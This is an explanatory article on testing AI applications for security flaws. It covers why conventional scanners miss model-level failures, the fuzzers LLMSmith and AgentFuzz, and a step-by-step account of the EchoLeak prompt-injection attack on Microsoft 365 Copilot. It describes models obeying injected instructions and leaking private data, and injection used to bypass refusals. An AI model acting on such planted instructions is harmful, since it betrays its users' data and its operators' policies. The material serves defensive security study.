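# AI-based penetration testing of AI systems, and the limits of conventional security scanners

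## What is being tested, and what a security scanner does

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) describe it as people using tools and their own expertise to simulate attackers. Automatic scanners do the repetitive part of the work by checking code, software libraries, network services or web pages for known kinds of flaw.

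"AI penetration testing" can mean using AI to attack ordinary software, for instance by hunting for bugs in a web server, or using it to attack another AI system. In the second case, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) composes messages meant to make another language model, or the application around it, break its rules. Security teams are interested in AI that attacks AI because they already own scanners and do not know whether these are enough for a chatbot or an agent (a program that acts on its own towards a set goal). According to OWASP's *Red Teaming*, a page from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, traditional application security practices are "no longer sufficient" for such systems. How far that holds depends on the part of the system being tested.

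### A help-desk assistant

Consider a company whose employees get technical help from an assistant on an internal web page. A question passes through it as follows.

1. An employee types a question. An input filter checks the message and blocks it if it matches a list of forbidden content.
2. A search program picks passages from the company's manuals, policies and supplier documents that bear on the question. This design goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation.
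3. The application joins three things into one text: the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, such as "answer only technical questions" and "never show one employee another employee's tickets".
4. The model reads the text and writes either a reply or a request to use the database tool, which looks up support tickets. In the latter case the application runs the lookup, adds the result to the text, and the model continues.
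5. The web page displays the reply.

Most of this is ordinary software. The login, the filter, the database query and the code that draws the page behave the same way each time, and a programmer can read what they do. Step 3 is different. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, a penetration tester's post for the security consultancy NVISO, points out that a language model processes everything as a single stream of text, with no separation of privilege between the operator's instructions and a paragraph from a supplier's manual. The model therefore cannot reliably tell trusted from untrusted text. Its behaviour also cannot be read in the source code, because it comes from training data and whatever text arrives at the time.

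### What counts as a finding for a conventional scanner

In their guide, written after a 2021 executive order on US cybersecurity, Black and colleagues recommend eleven techniques as a minimum for software developers. Four of them correspond to the scanners a security team is likely to own.

Static code analysis examines a program without running it. The simplest tools search for any use of an outdated function; better ones look for patterns that suggest a vulnerability and trace how a dangerous value could reach a sensitive operation. Each finding is a warning that points to a file and a line. In the help-desk assistant, a static analyser could flag code that pastes text from the model straight into a database query, a familiar pattern of SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command. Black and colleagues note that some warnings are false alarms, that the tools usually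 cannot determine whether a weakness is exploitable in practice, and that they have difficulty with authentication and access control.

Dependency scanning lists the outside libraries a program uses and compares them with databases of known vulnerabilities, such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The scanner reports a finding when a library matches an entry, for example when the assistant's web framework is a version with a reported flaw. It reports nothing for a library that is missing from its database, even if that library has a flaw.

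A web application scanner tests the running system. It clicks buttons, fills in fields and submits forms as a user would, and monitors the responses for anomalies. A typical anomaly is an error message that contains an internal table name. When an input causes an anomaly, the scanner can send variations of that input to investigate.

Fuzzing, which generates many varied inputs and keeps the informative ones, produces the largest volume of tests. Mutation-based fuzzers alter existing inputs, while generation-based fuzzers build new ones from a formal description of valid input. The difference matters because random changes rarely get deep into a program. A date field, for example, will reject nearly every random string before any interesting code runs. Modern fuzzers therefore record which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that open new paths. Only a tiny fraction of inputs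 cause problems, and fuzzers detect these crudely, usually by checking whether the application crashed. Extra instrumentation can detect other problems, such as a read outside the permitted memory.

All four tools depend on a sign of failure that a program can recognise without understanding the application's purpose: a matched pattern, a version number on a list, an error message or a crash. If the help-desk assistant tells an employee, in a polite and grammatical sentence, what a colleague wrote in a private ticket, there is no such sign. The server reports success and the page loads normally, and the reply is a failure only under the operator's policy.

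NVISO's post describes a team that shipped a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against known attacks, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the test suite did not contain. The post says there was "No exploit, no crash." It does not name the team, so the story illustrates this kind of failure but does not show how common it is. The post adds that traditional tests still apply to the layer around the model, including authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limits. Black and colleagues list machine-learning code among the kinds of software that need specialised testing beyond their minimum, and leave that testing out of their scope.

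A tester can sometimes create the missing sign by planting a unique string in a ticket that the current user has no right to see. A plain text search of the replies will then detect that particular leak. But someone has to decide beforehand what a bad reply would contain, and for most policies no single string would be enough.

### Terms for attacks and tests

A guardrail is any rule, filter, classifier or instruction meant to keep a model's inputs, outputs or actions within a policy. The help-desk assistant's input filter is a guardrail, and so is the line in its system prompt that restricts it to technical questions.

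A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. If an assistant is forbidden to write poems and an employee gets it to write a birthday poem by presenting the request as part of a game, he has jailbroken it, even though the poem is harmless. The glossary in NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives a similar definition, describing an attack by the system's user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output.

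In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads, diverting it from what its user or operator wants. Suppose a printer manual in the company's document store contains an instruction for AI assistants to recommend the supplier's toner. When an employee asks how to clear a paper jam, the search program retrieves the manual, and the answer ends with an advertisement for the toner. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the model consumes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions, so the term overlaps with jailbreaking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications for the third year in a row, despite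 relatively few recorded incidents.

Red-teaming is a structured effort, often adversarial, to find flaws in an AI system, including behaviour that nobody foresaw. Five colleagues who spend an afternoon trying to get the help-desk assistant to discuss football results are red-teaming it on a small scale. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out a more formal process with eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation.

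A large language model (LLM) scanner automates part of this testing. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found the same architecture in the four tools they compared in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. One component supplies adversarial prompts, the target (the model, application or agent under test) replies, and another component decides whether the attack worked. The prompts may come from a stored collection or from an attacker model, a language model that writes them during the test.

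The judge is the component that determines whether an attack succeeded, much as a crash indicates a failure in fuzzing. For the birthday poem, a simple judge could be a rule that counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. A more elaborate judge is a second language model that receives the reply and the policy and classifies the reply. Both kinds make mistakes, which affect every success rate based on their classifications.

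In a static test, the attacks are fixed beforehand and do not change with the target's responses. The company might send the same 500 stored messages to the help-desk assistant before each release, which makes releases easy to compare but covers only the attacks in the collection. An adaptive test revises its attacks based on how the target or its guardrails respond. For example, if the assistant declines to write the poem, the attacker model reads the refusal, rewords the request and sends it again. Using an attacker model does not by itself make a test adaptive, because a model that writes 500 new messages without seeing any replies is still running a static test. Defences that hold in static tests can fail badly against attackers that adapt.

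### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. If a tester sends the help-desk assistant 200 attacks and the judge counts eight successes, the rate is 4%. Some testers count scenarios instead of single attacks, which can give a different figure for the same assistant. If the 200 attacks were four attempts at each of 50 forbidden goals, the share of goals reached would be 4% if the eight successes fell on two goals and 16% if they fell on eight.

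In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is meaningful only under a stated threat model. The threat model fixes what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. They liken comparing rates from different threat models to comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a problem that adding more patients would not fix. A precise definition of success can also fail to capture the intended concept. For example, one could define unsafe behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would not show how often replies are unsafe.

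An attacker who fails can usually try again. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck", and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

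1 − (1 − p)^k.

The same expression appears in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), where p stands for the chance of failure. For p = 1% and k = 100, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. A program can send 299 messages in an afternoon, so a rate of 1% in a test report is less reassuring than it may look.

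The formula applies only if every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt influences another. It clearly doesn't apply to an assistant that always gives the same reply to the same message, because sending that message a hundred times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

When success probabilities differ between requests, putting their average into the formula overstates the share of requests that will succeed within k tries each. Suppose that one forbidden request in a hundred always works on the assistant and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who draws a new request at random for each of a hundred attempts has the 63% chance of success that the formula gives, but one who picks a single request at random and repeats it a hundred times has only a 1% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models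 under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates these cases for this reason.

Such differences are large in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated a success probability for each of 100 harmful prompts at several temperatures (settings that control how random a model's choice of words is). The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the probabilities for individual prompts became far more varied. For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average over many prompts improves more slowly, because only the resistant prompts remain once the easy ones have succeeded. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this to explain why earlier experiments had found a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls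 as a power of k. The results in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) do not fit a clean power law. Extrapolating from a hundred attempts to ten thousand therefore requires an assumption about the most resistant prompts, for which a short test provides the least data.

Attempts can also affect one another. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. But if a help desk locks an account after ten blocked messages, the chance of success drops to zero.

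Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, then after a hundred independent attempts per goal it will have credited the attacker with at least one success on about 63% of goals, even if the target never gave a harmful reply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate can vary by judge when the same requests are sent repeatedly without changing a word. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases put the rate at 100%, a language model as judge put it at 50%, and an informal review by hand put it at 42%. Even the lowest figure means that a request the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on a later try.

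## Conventional scanners on an application built around a language model

Most of the help-desk assistant is ordinary software, so a security team can begin with the scanners it already owns. To see how far they get, suppose that the assistant has four faults:

- Its web framework is an old version with a published vulnerability.
- The database tool pastes text that the model wrote straight into a database query.
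- The web page inserts the model's reply as raw HTML, so a script in the reply would run in the employee's browser.
- The database tool can read everybody's tickets, and only a line in the system prompt tells the model to keep them apart.

The dependency scanner reports the old framework. It would also report LangChain or LlamaIndex, two popular libraries for building applications around language models, if the installed version were listed in a vulnerability database. The other three faults are in the company's own code and its instructions to the model, which this scanner does not check.

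A static analyser can find the database fault and the web-page fault, but it will miss both if its rules count only web forms and uploaded files as outside text, because the dangerous text comes from the model's reply. The ticket fault is harder to find because the query is well formed and the code does what its programmer intended. The code doesn't check who is asking, and Black and colleagues count access control among the things that static analysers handle badly.

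A web application scanner submits its usual test strings to the chat box. In an ordinary search form, such a string reaches the database unchanged. In an AI assistant, the model processes the string first and may reply that it looks like a fragment of SQL. The page loads normally and the scanner records no anomaly, although the database flaw is still there. The scanner has a better chance of finding cross-site scripting, a flaw in the web page, if the model happens to repeat the string in its reply. Securing's *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs*, a review of bug-bounty reports on open-source applications, includes this kind of flaw.

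A fuzzer that sends random strings to the chat box will find few bugs, since the model answers almost any input and nothing crashes. The same fuzzer may find a bug in the program that reads the suppliers' PDF files. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide separate from its red-teaming manual, treats document parsers, search endpoints and the database of indexed passages as ordinary attack surface that needs conventional testing regardless of what the model does.

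None of the four tools is likely to report the ticket fault, but an ordinary test can catch it. OWASP advises testers to bypass the model and send crafted requests directly to the layer that controls access. If a test program uses one employee's name to request a colleague's ticket and the database tool returns it, the fault is in the code, and rewording the system prompt will not fix it.

### Taint analysis with a model in the middle

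Static analysers find faults like the one in the database tool by taint analysis. The analyser marks some values as tainted, meaning that an outsider may control them, and follows them through the program. If the program computes one value from a tainted value, the result is tainted too. The method needs three lists:

- Sources are the places where tainted values enter, such as a web form.
- Sinks are operations that can do damage when given a bad value, such as running a database query, starting a shell command or executing a piece of text as program code.
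- Sanitisers are checks that make a value safe, for example by accepting only whole numbers.

A path from a source to a sink without a sanitiser on it is a finding.

In the help-desk assistant, the path runs from the employee's question through the model and the database tool to the query. The analyser cannot trace the part inside the model. The simplest remedy is to add the model's replies to the list of sources. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) supports this, describing language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing software sinks. JFrog (2024), a software company writing about a code-execution flaw in the database library Vanna.AI, points out that prompt injection is much less dangerous when the model is not connected to anything that can act.

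Agents also call their tools in a way that is hard to analyse statically. The model's reply contains the name of a tool, and the program looks up that name in a list and runs the matching tool. This is an indirect call, so no line of the source code connects the reply to the database tool in particular. An analyser misses the fault if it connects the call to no tool, but connecting it to every tool raises false alarms.

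### LLMSmith: following calls backwards

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to search this kind of code systematically for remote code execution (RCE), a flaw that lets an outsider run programs on the server. Many frameworks are exposed to this flaw by design because they prompt the model to write code that answers the user's question, and then run that code.

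Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at a sink such as Python's "exec" function, which runs text as code. It searches the project for files that mention the function, identifies which functions in those files call it, and repeats the search for each caller. The search stops when it reaches a function that application developers use directly. This produces a call chain, a list of functions that leads from that function to the sink.

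LLMSmith does not check whether a user's text travels along the chain. Liu, Deng and colleagues left that analysis out because it is slow on large frameworks, and checked the chains by hand. Without it, the tool took only about 20 seconds to extract 51 chains from 11 frameworks, while PyCG, an analyser for Python, found 13 and failed to finish on LangChain within 24 hours. Of the 51 chains, 44 could lead to the execution of arbitrary code, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. The team counted 20 distinct vulnerabilities, and developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen received a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so a dependency scanner can now find them by checking version numbers.

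The team then tried 51 applications that seemed likely to use the affected frameworks, and attacked 17 of them successfully, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. Some applications returned a plausible result for code they had never run, because the model had made the result up, a problem that does not arise with ordinary software. LLMSmith therefore starts with three tests whose results a model is very unlikely to guess, such as the hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of a random string. It moves to the next stage only if the application gets at least two right.

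### AgentFuzz: writing requests that reach the dangerous function

A different team, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), replaced the manual check with fuzzing in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. Their tool, AgentFuzz, targets taint-style sinks and tries to write a natural-language request that leads the agent to each one. GPTFuzzer also fuzzes prompts, but it tries to jailbreak a model, whereas AgentFuzz looks for flaws in the code around the model.

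1. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, finds the place in the code where the agent calls the sink and traces the callers backwards. AgentFuzz keeps the names of the classes and functions on the way.
2. A language model infers from these names what the component does and writes a request that should make the agent use it. For a chain that runs through a function called "search_tickets", the request might be "Find tickets about printers on floor 3".
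3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent and records which functions run.
4. It scores the request and adds it to a pool.
5. It takes the request with the highest score, revises it and sends the new version, repeating this until it succeeds or five minutes have passed.

The score is F = αS + βD − P. S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of the target component. D is x^(−k), where x is the shortest distance, in steps through the program, between the functions that ran and the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz chooses the same request or call chain.

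In the experiments, α and β were both 0.5 and k was 1, so the mark could add up to five points to a request's score and the distance at most half a point. A request with a mark of 8 that comes within two steps of the sink starts at 4.25. Each time AgentFuzz chooses it, the penalty subtracts 0.3. After one unsuccessful revision, its score is 3.95, which is lower than the 4.0 of an untried request from another chain with the same mark but no measurable distance. The penalty keeps the search from spending all its time on one request that looks promising but leads nowhere.

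A language model chooses between two kinds of revision. If the agent used the wrong tool, the attacker model rewords the request, using its earlier attempts and their scores. If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code stopped it short of the sink, AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver to find an input that meets the condition. Suppose the ticket search runs a query only when its input contains "ticket:". AgentFuzz runs the component while tracking how each value depends on the input, and the solver then supplies an input that meets the condition. To get that input through the model, AgentFuzz finds the longest piece of text that the request and the tool's input share, here "printers on floor 3", and replaces it with the new value.

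When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and monitors the sink from inside the program. If the value arrives in a form that the sink would execute, AgentFuzz reports a vulnerability, with the request as proof. In the terms of the previous section, this is an adaptive test with an attacker model, but its judge is a rule that checks for an event in the code, so nobody has to decide whether a reply is harmful.

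### What AgentFuzz found

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents, each with a web interface and more than 1,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity). The agents contained 828 calls to sinks. AgentFuzz reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents, including AutoGPT, LangFlow and Microsoft's TaskWeaver, and the team confirmed all 34 by hand. Twenty-three had received CVE numbers by publication, according to the paper's abstract and itemised tables, although the figure in one passage is 27.

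The flaws were of types that predate language models. Thirteen were code injection, and ten were server-side request forgery, in which attackers make the server fetch an address they choose. Five let an attacker run shell commands, four were SQL injection, and two let an attacker abuse a template engine, which inserts text into prepared pages.

The test value in a report is harmless, so the team also checked whether a real attack would succeed, and it did in all 34 cases. Fourteen required prompt injection to overcome the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and five required bypassing restrictions on what the code could do. Two of these required both, and 17 required neither. The developer's instructions in TaskWeaver, for instance, told the model to reject requests with potential security risks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that agent developers tend to rely on such instructions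 even where an ordinary check in the code would be enough. Some developers isolated the tool that runs code but left a dangerous function in the program that reads the model's replies.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might refuse more of the 14 attacks that depended on overcoming GPT-4o's refusals. But the faulty code would remain, and would become exploitable again whenever somebody found a better wording or the company switched models.

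The team also ran LLMSmith and four versions of AgentFuzz, each with one part disabled or replaced, on the same agents. The table gives the results against 35 known flaws.

| Tool or version | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz, complete | 34 | 0 |
| AgentFuzz, scoring by distance without the language model's mark | 27 | 0 |
| AgentFuzz, choosing requests at random | 26 | 0 |
| AgentFuzz, without revision | 25 | 0 |
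| AgentFuzz, starting from stored attack strings | 19 | 0 |
| LLMSmith | 10 | 332 |

AgentFuzz found most of the flaws with the first request that the language model wrote from the names in the code, and revising the requests found nine more. It found 15 fewer flaws when it started from stored attack strings, which came from LLMSmith and from two open-source web scanners, Wapiti and ZAP. This is only indirect evidence about conventional web scanners, because the team did not run Wapiti or ZAP themselves. AgentFuzz still revised the strings and monitored the sinks from inside the application. A web scanner working from outside can do neither, so it would probably find fewer flaws.

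Of LLMSmith's 342 warnings, 332 were false alarms, a far higher rate than the 13.7% in its own evaluation. The comparison counts every call chain as a reported vulnerability, whereas the LLMSmith paper treats the chains as candidates for manual checking. Still, a security team would have had to go through all 342 warnings to find ten flaws. Many of the false alarms concerned sinks whose input no user could control, or sinks behind a sanitiser that LLMSmith does not recognise. Of the 25 flaws that LLMSmith missed, nine lay behind indirect calls. The other 16 involved sinks that were not on its list of three functions, so a longer list might have caught some of them without any fuzzing.

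### How far to trust the AgentFuzz figures

The absence of false alarms is credible because AgentFuzz reports a flaw only after the test value has reached the sink. The CVE numbers also give some outside support. The 97% recall, the share of existing flaws that the tool found, is less reliable. The 35 known flaws are supposed to be everything that either tool detected, so flaws that both tools missed are not counted. By that definition the total should also be 34, since LLMSmith's ten flaws are all among AgentFuzz's 34. The team probably found the extra flaw while reading code, although they do not say so.

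For a better check, the team drew 83 sink calls at random from those AgentFuzz had not reported and examined them by hand. Users could not control the input to 78 of them, strict sanitisers protected four, and one was a real vulnerability. If the same proportion held among all the unreported calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws and its recall would be nearer 77%. This estimate rests on one vulnerability, so the true number of missed flaws could be much lower or several times higher. AgentFuzz tests single requests, but the flaw it missed, in an agent called Devika, needs two messages. The agent stores the harmful text after the first, and the text reaches the sink only during the second.

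The team tuned the weights in the scoring formula on some of the same 20 agents, which may inflate the results slightly. The paper's average of 121.8 minutes to find a flaw is the total computing time of 69 hours divided by the 34 flaws, so it includes all the searches that found nothing and does not show how long any particular flaw took to find. The 69 hours amount to almost exactly five minutes for each of the 828 sink calls. Each agent used about 0.69 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), which cost at most $6.90 at January 2025 prices.

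Access may matter more than cost for a company that wants to use AgentFuzz. The tool needs the application's source code, and someone has to instrument each agent to record its behaviour. The company can do this for the help-desk assistant, which it wrote itself, but not for an assistant it rents from a supplier.

Later work looks for other kinds of flaw. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* applied a similar method to requests that make an agent use up its memory, time or other resources, and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets flaws that arise when an agent uses several tools in sequence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues could not find enough documented flaws to build an independent benchmark. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) has since collected 116 in applications and their supporting software, though its purpose was to test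 automatic repair.

### Malware scanning of model files

A company that runs its own model usually downloads it as a file, and some file formats can carry programs as well as numbers. The best-known is Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer runs as soon as it loads the file. A model-file scanner reads these instructions without executing them and reports any that would start a shell, open a network connection or call another function on its list. Other formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of their layout, which removes this risk. The scan protects the computer that loads the model, but it does not check how the model behaves. If somebody has trained a model to recommend a certain brand of toner, its file will pass because the training changed only the numbers. To detect such tampering, OWASP recommends running the model on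 a test set of inputs and intended outputs.

### Web scanners that send prompts

Rapid7, Invicti and HCL AppScan say that their web application scanners now send prompts to a language model's interface and judge the replies. Adding this to an existing scanner makes practical sense because the scanner can already log in to the help-desk page, keep the session open, find the chat box and send its findings to the people who repair faults. A tool that tests both the model and the page can also report flaws that involve both, such as when a prompt can make the model write a script tag and the page then runs it. OWASP makes a similar argument for agents, whose tool servers may have ordinary flaws such as SQL injection, and calls an integrated view "more effective than either alone".

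These are the vendors' own claims, and they do not establish how many faults the new checks find or how often they raise false alarms. A web scanner that sends adversarial prompts and uses a judge to score the replies contains an LLM scanner, whatever the product is called. The quality of that part's results depends on its prompts and its judge, so a buyer should ask whether the prompts are fixed or change with the replies, and how the vendor measured the judge's mistakes.

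A company can also test the scanner on two copies of its help-desk assistant, one with the ticket fault and one with a proper access check, after planting a unique string in tickets that the test user has no right to see. If the scanner reports a data leak in both copies, its judge is unreliable. If it reports none in either, its prompts failed to trigger the known fault or its judge missed the leak. Repeating the scan several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

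### How OWASP divides the work

OWASP's *AI security testing* separates three activities. Conventional security testing covers the ordinary software. Model performance validation checks whether the model still meets its acceptance criteria, and can reveal tampering with its training. AI security testing simulates attacks to test whether the model withstands them. For agents, the guide combines conventional and AI security testing, and recommends penetration tests at four levels: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and the messages between agents.

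The division is most useful where one symptom can have several causes, as when the help-desk assistant quotes a confidential document. OWASP recommends testing the search program separately by querying the index directly under different users' credentials. The search program fails the test if it returns passages that a user has no right to read, even if the model declines to quote them. Testers should also put a test instruction into a document, feed it through the real indexing process and confirm that the search retrieves it before checking whether the model obeys. A conventional scanner would have no reason to flag such a document, which is a valid file containing an unwanted instruction. EchoLeak, a data-leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also involved instructions hidden in content that the assistant retrieved.

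The red-teaming manual that OWASP released in October 2026 is instead organised by the stages of an engagement. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, summarised the draft released for comment in July. In that draft, testers first plan the engagement and gather information about the target's design, behaviour and defences. They then map its data flows, its trust boundaries and the points where someone can reach or influence it. The exploitation phase covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned training data and documents, and attempts to copy the model. Later phases examine whether an attack can outlast a single chat by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, and how much damage the attack does.

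Judging by their titles and NeuralTrust's description, none of the eight phases is devoted to conventional scanning alone, so a team that follows the manual still has to decide where its existing scanners fit. The mapping phase is a natural place, because a list of every interface also shows which ones are ordinary software. The two kinds of testing overlap again at the end, when testers add each successful attack to the automatic checks that run whenever developers change the code. Such a check can confirm that the repaired database query no longer accepts harmful text, whatever the model writes, but for a jailbreak it shows only that one particular wording has stopped working.

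## EchoLeak, a data-leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed much like the help-desk assistant, but it searches more widely, through an employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click anything, only keep using Copilot as usual. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft the same month.

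*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

The attack could expose anything in the text the model was reading. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written by the head of the team that found the flaw, lists the chat history, any emails and files that Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attacker could not reach files that the employee was not allowed to read.

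Nobody has reported a real attack. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks the flaw as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Much of this assurance has to come from Microsoft, because Copilot runs on its servers. A victim would have had little to report, since the researchers' email also got Copilot to leave that email out of the sources for its answer.

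Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to the record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. Both scores assume that an attacker needs no account and no action from the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft judged that the harm extends beyond the faulty component and slightly affects the integrity of data as well as its secrecy.

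Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was a first is narrower than it may sound. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack needed a click. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short commentary on the disclosure, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

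### How the data got out

In outline, the attack had five links:

1. The outsider sends an email containing instructions for the model. Microsoft's injection classifier, a guardrail that should stop such text before the model reads it, lets the email through because the instructions could pass for instructions to the employee.
2. The employee asks Copilot a question about work. The search program retrieves the email along with internal documents, and all of them go into the model's input.
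3. The model follows the email. It picks a sensitive detail out of the internal material and writes it into a web address in its answer.
4. An output filter should remove addresses outside the company, but it recognises only some of the ways to write one.
5. The address is that of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it automatically. The page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images, should prevent this. But the list includes a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and this service delivers the detail to the outsider's server.

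### Which links a conventional tool could have flagged

Conventional tools had their best chance of detecting EchoLeak at the end of the attack chain. A service that fetches any address it receives may have a server-side request forgery flaw, a type that AgentFuzz also found. A web application scanner tests for this flaw by submitting the address of a server that the tester controls and checking whether that server receives a request. A scanner run against the Teams service might have reported the behaviour, but the service's owners could reasonably have dismissed the report because the service appears to be meant to fetch outside content for previews.

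A scanner can also read a page's content security policy and warn about overly broad entries. Microsoft's policy, which Ravia reproduces, allowed broad groups of addresses. Neither warning would have shown that emails could be stolen, because the danger arose only when Copilot could write private data into an address that the service would then fetch.

An ordinary test could also have found the flaw in the link filter. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a simple notation for links and formatting that allows several ways to write the same link. A generation-based fuzzer could produce links in every permitted form, run them through the filter and check whether any outside address remains. The tester would need a clear statement of what the filter must remove, but no language model. A static analyser would have done worse, because even with the model's replies on its list of sources, it would probably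 have accepted the filter as a sanitiser without checking whether it was complete.

Nothing comparable exists for the third link. No line of code makes Copilot follow instructions in an email, so a static analyser has nothing to flag. A web scanner could observe the behaviour only by sending a suitable email, asking Copilot the right question and recognising what was wrong with the answer, which would be a test of the model rather than a conventional scan.

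The second link would have passed the test that catches the help-desk assistant's ticket fault, because Copilot retrieved only what the employee was allowed to read, including the email. Reddy and Gujral still class this link as broken access control, because outside content entered the same input as internal documents. Their criticism of the design is fair, but an ordinary access test checks only whether a user may read a document, not which documents may appear together.

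Reddy and Gujral assume that the email contains only text and no malware, so the company's usual mail filters would deliver it. Microsoft's classifier, which was built to catch this kind of attack, also missed it.

Only Microsoft could have run most of these tests. According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack. A customer's dependency scanner could not have used the CVE record to find the flaw, because Copilot is a hosted service and the record lists no version to compare. A company monitoring its own network would have seen an employee's browser contacting a Microsoft address.

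In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the research agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the request might never appear in the customer's monitoring, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### Why scanners miss the model's part

Taint analysis shows the difficulty most clearly. It treats an email from outside as tainted, along with any answer a model produces after reading it. An analyser will therefore flag every answer for which Copilot retrieved an outside email. Each warning will be correct, because an outsider could have influenced the answer. But Copilot is meant to answer from emails, so the warnings do not separate an attack from normal use. In ordinary code, a sanitiser would end the tainted path. The model, however, reads instructions and data through one channel, and no sanitiser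 can remove the instructions from an email while leaving everything a reader might need.

The harmful text also has no fixed form that a scanner could look for. The researchers' email did not mention AI or Copilot, and Ravia writes that it could easily be taken for a message to its human recipient. Many ordinary office emails ask for documents or explain a procedure. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes it hard to train a classifier to tell injections from ordinary emails.

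Like the help-desk assistant's leak of a private ticket, the attack leaves no technical sign of failure. The employee sees at most what looks like a broken image.

A single test can also miss a real flaw. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers an attack on the coding assistant Cursor in which a web page hid a command for the model, and notes that the attack depends on the model and does not work every time. The Copilot attack can fail by chance at two steps, because the search program must retrieve the email and the model must then obey it. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing an email that matched questions on many subjects, but Ravia gives no success rate for the whole attack.

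If the search retrieves the email for one question in five and the model follows its instructions in half of those cases, the attack works on 10% of questions. A scanner that tries once will miss the flaw 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of detecting it takes 29 independent attempts. One failed attack after a patch doesn't show that the patch worked, since the attack might also have failed before it.

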